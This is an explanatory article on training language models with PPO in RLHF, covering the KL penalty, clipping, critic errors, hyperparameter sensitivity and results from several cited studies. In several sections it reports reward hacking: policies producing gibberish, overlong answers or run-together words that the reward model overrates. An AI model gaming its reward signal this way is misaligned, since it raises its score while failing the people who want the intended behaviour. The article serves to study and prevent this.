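# PPO in RLHF: hyperparameter sensitivity, KL coefficient drift and reward hacking

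## What is RLHF with PPO, and what is the KL penalty for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good summarization, but where people can judge which of two answers is better. Labelers compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. Early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, for the last step. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process with many more rounds of training, and reports that several newer algorithms leave out parts of PPO. The original method is still the one to learn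 first because much of the later work modifies it.

### The three stages

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with fragments of web page text. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses that people have written to a set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

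The second stage produces the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and training minimises the average over those pairs of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other response, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response to the second, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these odds, so the InstructGPT team shifted the scores to make the labelers' own demonstrations average 0.

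When the same team held out whole groups of labelers, the reward models predicted those labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, not far below the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. But this still leaves many responses with the wrong score, and the third stage trains the language model towards high scores whether or not they are correct.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. It needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human labels. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

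### One prompt through one PPO step

RLHF with PPO uses four models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The reward model scores the policy's responses. The critic predicts the remaining reward at each token of a response. PPO updates only the policy and the critic. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the policy and the reference model both start from the fine-tuned model, while the critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

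Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of France." The policy samples the response "Happily! Paris." and the reward model gives it a score of 1.5. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The reference model then computes the probability it assigns to each token in that response.

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
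| Happily | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| ! | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.22 |

The last column adds up to 2.26, with most of that coming from one word. The total is the natural logarithm of 9.6, which means the policy is 9.6 times as likely as the reference model to produce this response.

The KL distance (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of this sum over many prompts x and many responses y sampled from the policy π:

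KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence measures how much more probability, on average and on a log scale, the policy gives to its own responses than the reference model does. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. A single token can contribute a negative amount, as the full stop does here, but the true average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, aimed for 10 nats when training GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone. That corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 22,000 for the whole 24-token continuation, or about 1.5 per token.

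PPO does not train on the raw score r. It trains on a penalised reward, which Ziegler and colleagues define as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL coefficient, β, is the weight on the penalty. With β = 0.1, the example response gets a total reward of 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.26, or 1.27. With β = 1, the total is −0.76, because the penalty outweighs the reward model's positive score. With β = 0.01, the penalty lowers the reward by only about 0.02.

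Implementations usually apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token. The critic predicts the sum of the remaining rewards and penalties, and each token's advantage is the actual sum minus this prediction. With β = 0.1 and later rewards weighted the same as earlier ones, the example works out as follows.

| Token | Reward at this token | Reward from here to the end | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
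|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happily | −0.21 | 1.27 | 1.00 | +0.27 |
| ! | −0.04 | 1.48 | 1.30 | +0.18 |
| Paris | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.60 | −0.08 |
| . | +1.52 | 1.52 | 1.50 | +0.02 |

"Happily" paid the largest penalty and still came out ahead, so the update will make it more likely. "Paris" is the correct answer, and the update will make it slightly less likely, because the critic happened to expect too much at that point. Over many samples such errors ought to wash out, provided the critic is any good. (Most PPO code replaces the plain subtraction with generalised advantage estimation, which blends in the critic's later predictions to reduce noise.)

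PPO then updates the critic and the policy. The critic learns to predict the rewards actually received by minimising its squared error. The policy learns to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. PPO discourages the policy from moving far from the one that generated the samples, which is why it is called "proximal" policy optimisation.

### The clip range

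Sampling responses is expensive, so PPO reuses each batch for several passes; Ziegler and colleagues made four. The danger is that the advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses, and after a pass or two the policy is no longer that one. Let ρ be the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability that the token had when the old policy sampled it. The objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed is to maximise the average over tokens of

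min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and clip(…) cuts ρ off at the two limits. Their suggested ε is 0.2. Every token starts at ρ = 1. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2 and is flat from there on, so further increases earn nothing. "Happily" started at 0.40, and the incentive to raise it stops at 0.48. With a negative advantage the flat part lies below 0.8, so the pressure on "Paris" ends once its probability has dropped from 0.95 to 0.76.

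The minimum handles the opposite case, where a token with a positive advantage has become less likely. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so the gradient pulls the token's probability back up at full strength. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability past the limit, but updates for other tokens can still carry it past because all tokens share the same network weights.

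Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither a clip nor a penalty, it was −0.39, though one task, a running robot, made the average negative. These experiments used small networks to control robot joints, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

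### Two limits on movement

The clip and the KL penalty in RLHF are separate safeguards, but they are easy to confuse, partly because the 2017 paper also tested a KL penalty, with a coefficient called β, as an alternative to clipping. (It did somewhat worse than clipping, scoring 0.74 in its best setting.) That penalty measures distance from the old policy, which sampled the current batch, whereas the RLHF penalty measures distance from the reference model, which stays fixed.

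The clip limits each update relative to the policy at the start of that update, so the limit moves as the policy changes. In the example, the probability of "Happily" rose from 0.05 to 0.40, a factor of eight. Increases of 20% per update can produce that rise in twelve updates while staying within the clip range. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. Over a run of that length, the clip sets no useful bound on where the policy ends up.

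The KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference model, but it doesn't limit the size of the first update. On the first batch the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect until the policy has moved. Clipping limits individual updates but not total drift, so a run with a sensible clip range ε and a negligible KL coefficient β can still move the policy very far from the reference model in small steps.

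### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues describe three purposes for the penalty. One is to act as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. The penalised reward equals r + β log π_ref − β log π, and the average of −log π is by definition the policy's entropy. A policy that always produced the same response would have zero entropy and so receive no bonus.

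The penalty also keeps the policy writing the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. The reward model learned from responses that the starting model wrote, so its scores are extrapolation on text that the starting model would hardly ever produce. Ouyang and colleagues include the penalty for this reason, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Over-optimisation is further training that raises the score while real quality falls.

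The KL penalty's remaining purpose is specific to the style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model defined the part of the goal that the labels didn't cover.

The mathematics shows how β divides the work. For a given reward and coefficient, the best possible policy is

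π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

which is the reference model's distribution, tilted towards high reward. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the optimal policy prefers the better one by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and small errors in the score now decide nearly everything.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the KL penalty, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Whatever the story so far, the policy continued it with strings such as "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, still without the KL penalty, produced a different kind of gibberish with about the same score. So, at least here, the penalty helps by keeping the output close to natural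 language rather than by making it more varied.

### Collapse and reward hacking

That experiment shows both collapse and reward hacking. Collapse is a training failure in which the outputs degenerate or the reward crashes. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal, without doing what people wanted. The gibberish was an example of both because it was degenerate text with a nearly perfect score.

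Optimisation failure and reward hacking can each occur alone. When Zheng and colleagues started PPO from a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, its command of language deteriorated badly and its rewards stayed below those of the fine-tuned policy, but it was not exploiting the reward model. In their ordinary PPO runs, training losses converged smoothly and rewards climbed, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the responses better. The policy had settled into longer, more uniform answers that the reward model overrated. The paper calls this "pattern collapse", an unfortunate name for reward hacking that occurred while optimisation was working well.

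Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that a run is healthy. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy kept writing natural language, but because the labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, it soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep and only found out when training had finished. This doesn't really count as reward hacking, since the policy was correctly maximising a reward with the wrong sign, but checking for gibberish would not have caught it.

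Collapse and reward hacking need different remedies. Fixing a collapse means checking the size of the updates, the critic and the starting model. Those repairs do little against reward hacking, because the optimiser is already succeeding at raising the score. A lower learning rate would probably lead to the same long, overrated answers a few thousand steps later. The remedies for reward hacking are to correct the score using fresh comparisons of the policy's current responses, or to limit how far the policy can move from the text on which the score was reliable.

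## Why do four interacting models make PPO fragile?

In PPO, the policy writes its own training text and the other models' outputs determine how it is updated, so an error in one model changes what the others work on at the next step. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it trains one model on a fixed set of answers. Zheng and colleagues say that coordinating four models makes training hard to scale, and they attribute PPO's sensitivity to hyperparameters to sparse reward and poor exploration. The effects of sparse reward are difficult to separate from those of the interaction between models, because much of the harm from sparse reward comes through the critic, which is one of the four.

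### How an error in one model reaches the others

The reward model is frozen, but its accuracy can still fall because each policy update changes the responses it has to score. In an extreme case, described in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others, then tested it on pairs written by the model they wanted to improve. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, close to chance. PPO moves the policy away from the reward model's training data more gradually, but every scoring error along the way goes into an update, since PPO has no other information about quality.

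The reward model's scores are also not comparable across prompts, because its training loss uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Kutalev and Markoff point out that a very good answer to one request might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. The critic has to learn each prompt's typical score from few examples. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes summarisation runs in which each prompt came up only eight or nine times during training.

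The critic's target also moves. The critic predicts the reward still to come under the current policy, so each policy update makes its training data slightly out of date. That reward includes the KL penalties, so changing β changes the correct prediction even if the policy and the reward model stay the same. In the earlier example, "Happily! Paris.", raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the correct prediction at the first token from 1.27 to 1.05 and raises it at "Paris" from 1.52 to 1.54. A critic that was exactly right before the change now predicts too much reward at the first token and slightly too little at "Paris".

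### Generalised advantage estimation

The worked example in the previous section computed each advantage as the actual sum of later rewards minus the critic's prediction. That sum is noisy, because it depends on everything the policy happened to sample afterwards. The alternative is to look one token ahead and trust the critic from there:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at token t, including any penalty, V(s_t) is the critic's prediction from the text before that token, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. After the last token V is zero. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these one-step differences with shrinking weights:

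A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Zheng and colleagues derive this as a weighted average of estimates. The k-th estimate uses k real rewards and then the critic's prediction, and its weight is (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). At λ = 0, only the first δ counts. At λ = 1 (with γ = 1), the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the plain subtraction. A low λ reduces noise but makes the advantage depend more on the critic's errors. For the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the advantages are as follows.

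| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happily | +0.09 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| ! | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Paris | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| . | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

With λ = 0, the advantage of the exclamation mark is almost three times that of "Happily". The critic's prediction rises by 0.30 after each of them, so the difference comes from the larger KL penalty on "Happily". Both advantages would be negative without the rise in the critic's prediction, so whether the two tokens are credited correctly depends on whether the critic was right.

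Lambert gives γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 as the usual values. The reward model scores the whole response, so there is no good reason to discount. A λ of 0.95 barely matters over four tokens, but its effect compounds over longer responses. Only the last δ contains the reward model's score, and its weight in the first token's advantage is 0.07 for a 53-token summary and below 10⁻²² for a 1,000-token response. At that length, the opening tokens' advantages reflect the score only if the critic has already learned to predict it.

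### One score for a long response

Suppose that a 1,000-token solution goes wrong at token 200. The reward model (or an answer checker) returns one low number at the end. With γ = λ = 1 and no penalty, the difference between the advantages of two neighbouring tokens is

A_t − A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The final score has dropped out. It determines whether the tokens as a group become more or less likely, but only the critic's estimates can distinguish token 200 from the others.

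Critics seem to be bad at predicting how each part of a response changes the chance of a right answer. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from points inside a response, counted how many reached the right answer, and compared the changes in that success rate with the changes the critic predicted. In one solution, the success rate fell by 0.992 across the false claim "The only solution is x=0", but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across the evaluated responses, the share of changes whose direction the critic got right fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last.

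Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer a partial explanation. In the same setting the critic's target is the same number R at every token of a response, and the average squared error of its predictions v_t splits into two parts:

mean of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + mean of (v_t − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average prediction. The last term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss on any single response favours a flat line. This doesn't make a flat line the right answer. Over enough responses, squared error is lowest when the critic predicts the true average outcome from each point, and that does vary. But the critic sees few responses to each prompt, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all their preceding text, so they produce nearly the same gradient over and over. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens per response,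 its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. That supports their account, though the critic was still far from perfect.

The two papers share six authors, so they are hardly independent evidence. Both also study mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, where one wrong step can ruin a long solution. The critic may do better on short summaries. However, *VinePPO* (2024) had already reported that PPO's critic barely beat chance at ranking candidate reasoning steps. A bigger critic isn't an obvious fix, because *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that critic error does not fall reliably with model size and varies a lot with the random seed.

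### How a wrong critic discourages a good response

Suppose a good response scores 1, with γ = λ = 1 and no KL penalty. If the critic predicts 0.5 at every token, each token's advantage is +0.5 and PPO makes the response more likely. If the critic instead predicts 1.5 at every token, each advantage is −0.5 and PPO makes the same good response less likely.

In theory this is harmless. Zheng and colleagues restate the standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and affects only its noise. If a bad response to the same prompt scores 0, the over-optimistic critic gives it an advantage of −1.5, so PPO lowers its probability more sharply and the good response gains by comparison. But this offsetting effect requires many samples. If PPO drew only the good response for that prompt, the probability that response loses goes to unscored responses. When λ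 is below 1, the guarantee no longer holds, because the critic's predictions also stand in for part of the reward.

Most implementations therefore normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, which Huang and colleagues call whitening. The table below shows three invented batches, each with two equal groups of tokens.

| Batch | Tokens | Score | Critic | Raw advantage | Normalised |
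|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offset everywhere | Good response | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| | Bad response | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Error differs by prompt | Good response, prompt A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| | Bad response, prompt B | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Error differs by position | Good response, first half | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| | Good response, second half | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Normalisation fully corrects the uniform offset, giving the same +1 and −1 as a critic that predicted 0.5 for both responses. Normalisation does not help in the second batch, where PPO encourages the bad response at the expense of the good one. A reward model whose score level varies by prompt makes this kind of error likely. In the third batch, PPO learns to begin a response this way and not to finish it.

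The critic can make large errors at some token positions from the first batch, because it often starts as a copy of the reward model. The reward model learned to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a response. For one summary, Huang and colleagues report reward model outputs of −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth and 0.65 at the end. If the critic predicted these values and λ were 1, advantages within that response would range from near zero to 7.7.

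Huang and colleagues still recommend this starting point, citing earlier work in which it improved the policy's first updates. Zheng and colleagues found that training was more stable when they trained the critic alone before PPO. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who describe an open-source training framework in *OpenRLHF*, get a similar effect by freezing the policy for the first part of a run.

Normalisation can also destabilise training. Kutalev and Markoff first normalised the rewards with a moving average and standard deviation, and training often diverged without warning. Normalising the advantages in each batch worked much better. But dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at the same size even when there is nothing left to learn. Once the reward stopped rising, the gradients stayed as large as before and became chaotic, and the model slowly deteriorated. Their remedy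 was to stop training early or cut the learning rate.

### What the settings govern

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts and published the settings they used. The table groups the main ones by the part of PPO they affect.

| Part | Setting | What it controls | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Learning rate | Size of each policy step | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
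| | Clip range ε | Where the incentive to change a token's probability stops | 0.2 |
| Critic | Learning rate | How fast the critic follows the returns | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Value clipping | How far a prediction can usefully move within one batch | 0.2 |
| Sampling | Rollout batch size | Responses per batch | 512 |
| | Temperature | Variety of the sampled responses | 0.7 |
| | Maximum length | Where generation stops | 53 tokens |
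| | Missing end-of-text token | Score for an unfinished response | −1 |
| Reuse of samples | Minibatches | Pieces into which each batch is split | 1 |
| | PPO epochs | Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Advantage | γ | Discount on later rewards | 1 |
| | λ | Reliance on actual rewards over the critic | 0.95 |
| Reward | KL coefficient β | Weight on the KL penalty | 0.05 |
| | Reward normalisation | Scale of the rewards | Optional |

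Most such tables omit some choices that matter, such as how the loss is averaged over tokens. Lambert describes several ways to do this. If the code averages within each response first, each token in a four-token response has a weight of 1/4 and each token in a seven-token response has a weight of 1/7, so short responses get larger updates per token. If the code averages over all tokens at once, every token has the same weight.

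**Learning rate and epochs.** The number of gradient steps on each batch is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches. Huang and colleagues take four steps by making four passes over an undivided batch. Hu and colleagues make a single pass but take eight steps, because they split 1,024 responses into minibatches of 128, so fewer epochs can still mean more steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and doubling either the rate or the number of steps lets the policy move roughly twice as far before the next batch of samples.

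The clip doesn't restrain the first of these steps, because every ratio ρ still equals 1. If there is only one step per batch, the clip never acts, and the learning rate alone has to limit how far the policy moves. Lambert reports that training for Tülu 3, a family of open models, used four update iterations per batch at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

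The critic has to keep up with a changing policy, which is a reason to give it a higher learning rate than the policy. Hu and colleagues set the critic's rate to 18 times the policy's, Zheng and colleagues set it to 3.3 times, and Huang and colleagues used the same rate for both. All three groups got working models, so there is no universal ratio. If someone raises the policy's learning rate, a critic rate that worked before may become too low.

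Raising the maximum response length while keeping λ at 0.95 weakens the link between the score and the opening tokens, as the weights above show. A longer limit also changes how many responses finish. The reward model's scores on unfinished text are unreliable, so Huang and colleagues give any response without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1. This penalizes unfinished responses only when finished ones score above −1. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model's summary scored −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so an unfinished response would have scored higher than both.

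Some PPO code normalises advantages using each minibatch's own average. In a minibatch of 32 responses, the size Zheng and colleagues used, a few unusual scores can shift that average enough to change the sign of other responses' advantages. Hu and colleagues instead compute the normalisation statistics across all their GPUs.

Reward normalisation and β interact as well, since halving the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

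### Memory and the cost of a sweep

Trying many combinations of interacting settings is difficult with PPO, partly because each run needs so much memory. Training with Adam in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model needs only the weight, at two bytes. If all four models have seven billion parameters, the policy and critic take about 112 gigabytes each and the reference and reward models 14 each. The total is 252 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, before counting the working memory for the text. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model needs less than half as much.

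Hu and colleagues used 16 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter run: four for the policy, four for the critic, two each for the reference and reward models, and four for generating responses. Processing 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds. At 70 billion parameters, it took 4,489 seconds on 32 GPUs. About half of that time was spent on generation, which produces one token after another and is hard to speed up.

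Their test of training stability used 80,000 prompts. At the speeds above, one run takes about 10 hours for the smaller model and 4 days for the larger one. Testing every combination of three values for four settings takes 81 runs, or about 11 months on the 32 GPUs at 70 billion parameters. Repeating each run with several random seeds multiplies that time. In practice, most teams copy someone else's settings and change one or two, which is a poor way to find interactions between settings.

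Several techniques save memory, but some restrict other choices. Kutalev and Markoff loaded one full model and represented the other three as small sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters) on top of it. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory for their largest runs. Some frameworks merge the policy and critic into one network, but Hu and colleagues object that this prevents initializing the critic from the reward model.

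### When the generation and training software disagree

Because generation is slow, most systems run it in specialised software such as vLLM and compute the gradients in a separate training framework. Both load the same weights, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level GPU routines, numerical precision and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the gaps are sometimes large enough to change which token ranks first. The samples are therefore slightly off-policy, meaning that they come from a policy slightly different from the current one.

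This mismatch affects PPO through the ratio ρ. Suppose the generation software drew a token with probability 0.30 and the training framework computes 0.36 from the same weights. (Real gaps are usually much smaller.) If the code uses 0.30 as the old probability, ρ is 1.2 before any learning. With a clip range of 0.2 and a positive advantage, the token is already at the clipping limit. Lambert's remedy is to recompute the old probabilities in the training framework, so that ρ starts at 1. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, for the same reason.

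The same error can also affect the KL distance. If the policy's log-probabilities come from one program and the reference model's from the other, the penalty can be non-zero even when the two models are identical. The errors add up along the response, so a discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, comes to 1 nat after 1,000 tokens.

Numerical differences are not the only cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several others:

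- Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, so the reported probabilities may not be those that the software actually used. The fix is to report the distribution after the cut.
- Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens. Passing the original token numbers to the trainer avoids this.
- The generation software may hold an older version of the weights. This gap changes with every update, whereas the numerical one stays roughly constant.

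Recomputing the old probabilities fixes the starting point of ρ, but the samples still came from a different distribution. Truncated importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of the training framework's probability to the generation software's, up to a cap. Lambert reports a cap of 2 in one open-source framework. The cap limits how much a token with a very low probability in the generation software could dominate the update, but it leaves the correction incomplete for the tokens with the largest ratios.

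## How much do results change when the hyperparameters change?

Before RLHF became common, researchers already knew that PPO was sensitive to small choices. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined minor features of PPO code, such as how it rescales rewards. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the paper, much of PPO's improvement in reward may come from such features rather than the core algorithm. *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared many design choices in a single code base and found that the policy's starting point had a large effect, while normalising the advantages had little.

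Those studies used games and simulated robots, where the score is usually close to what the researcher wants, so a higher reward curve means a better setting. In RLHF, a higher reward can also come from reward hacking. Experiments on language models therefore have to measure stability, reward and judged quality separately, but few measure all three.

### Plain PPO on a 7B model

Zheng and colleagues tested which of these choices matter when the policy is a language model. Most of their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, fine-tuned on a million instructions. PPO training used 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic, and λ was 0.9. Each batch had 128 responses, split into minibatches of 32. They ran most comparisons on a random subset of the data and stopped each of those runs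 once they could judge it.

Plain PPO, without extra safeguards, produced the reward hacking described earlier. Rewards rose and losses converged, but judges saw no improvement. KL distance and response length also increased, while perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each token, and a value of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of prompts, the distribution of reward scores stayed the same while training was stable and later grew a long tail.

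From then on the team compared settings mainly by KL distance, length and perplexity. These metrics can detect that a policy has changed, but not whether it has improved. A learning rate of zero, for example, would look perfectly stable on all three. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance, and that RLHF still needs a better indicator of quality during training. They don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds, so small differences between their curves may be due to chance.

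### Rescaling and clipping the rewards

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards. Engstrom and colleagues had found it useful, but in the 7B experiments the training curves looked the same with and without it. This isn't very surprising, because if the code also normalises the advantages, multiplying every reward by a constant has almost no effect unless the reward is combined with a KL penalty.

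A stronger version subtracts the mean as well and cuts off extreme values:

r̃ = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

With δ = 0.3, every response that scores more than 0.3 standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of responses get either the maximum or the minimum reward, so the signal is nearly binary. This steadied training for a while, but the KL distance and the other warning signs kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expect a longer run to go wrong. Looser limits let the policy move further and reach higher rewards in the second half of training, but without a matching gain in human evaluations. The team therefore recommends combining a loose limit with another constraint on the policy.

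Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Combinations were less predictable. Clipping the advantages and clipping the critic's loss interfered with each other, and the paper names only two combinations that converged. One scaled the rewards and clipped the critic's loss, and the other normalised and clipped both rewards and advantages without clipping the critic's loss. This is direct evidence that a safeguard that works in one configuration can do harm in another.

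### Constraints on the policy

The KL penalty made the largest difference. A coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer and largely prevented the late deterioration seen without the penalty. Response quality improved even though the policy changed little, with the KL distance staying close to zero.

Zheng and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient and found that the weaker the penalty, the higher the reward and the larger the KL distance. All the runs fluctuated at the start.

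An entropy bonus was much more sensitive to its settings. The policy can keep increasing the bonus while everything else gets worse, so the bonus needs a cap. Changing the cap by only 10% made runs fail. Even when the bonus worked, it had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, and the team advises against using the bonus.

By contrast, changing PPO's clip range ε had little effect on the results. No value stabilised training as the KL penalty did, as expected if clipping limits single updates but not total drift. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update, also made no visible difference.

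The team also constrained the ratio ρ by keeping the reference model in its denominator throughout training, instead of the policy that generated the batch. This treats all the samples as if they were very old. The team expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Combined with the KL penalty, this constraint gave the smoothest runs of all, including at the start, but the final policy was worse.

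### PPO-max

Results depended more on the reward model than on the critic's starting point. A critic that started from the fine-tuned language model, with a new output layer, ended up about as good as one that started from the reward model. The paper recommends training the critic alone before PPO instead of gradually increasing the learning rate. After 200 steps of training, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass over the data, yet PPO runs that started from the 200-step version did poorly. So accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough to tell whether a reward model is ready for PPO.

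Zheng and colleagues put their preferred choices together in a recipe called PPO-max:

- Normalise and clip the rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
- Add the KL penalty.
- Start the critic from the reward model and train it alone before PPO begins.
- Clip the critic's loss and the gradients, and keep few old samples.
- Mix in some ordinary pre-training text, to limit the loss of general ability.

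A run with the PPO-max recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Annotators then compared the PPO-max models with the fine-tuned models they started from. On English harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5% of the time, and called the rest ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, fell after PPO, but including pre-training text made the drop smaller.

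These comparisons show that PPO-max improves on fine-tuning, but not how much each part contributes or whether PPO-max beats plain PPO stopped at the right moment. The recipe also normalises rewards while clipping the critic's loss, which isn't one of the two combinations that the same paper says converge. Gradient clipping had no visible effect, but the recipe includes it because most code does by default. PPO-max is best treated as one configuration that worked on these models.

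### Random seeds and model size

Unlike the 7B experiments, the study by Huang and colleagues included repeated runs. They trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran the whole pipeline with four random seeds at each size. In the original work, OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every stage and size without a search.

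This mostly worked, which counts against the idea that PPO always needs careful tuning. Quality rose with model size, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The failures were at 1B, where two runs reached KL distances of about 50 and 85 nats and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

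The optimisation worked in those two runs. With β = 0.05, a distance of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points of reward, and both runs still had a higher total reward than the others with that penalty included. The averages over the four seeds suggest that the reward model is a more likely cause of the problem.

| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5 | Standard deviation of scores |
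|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% | 1.66 |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% | 1.36 |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% | 1.91 |

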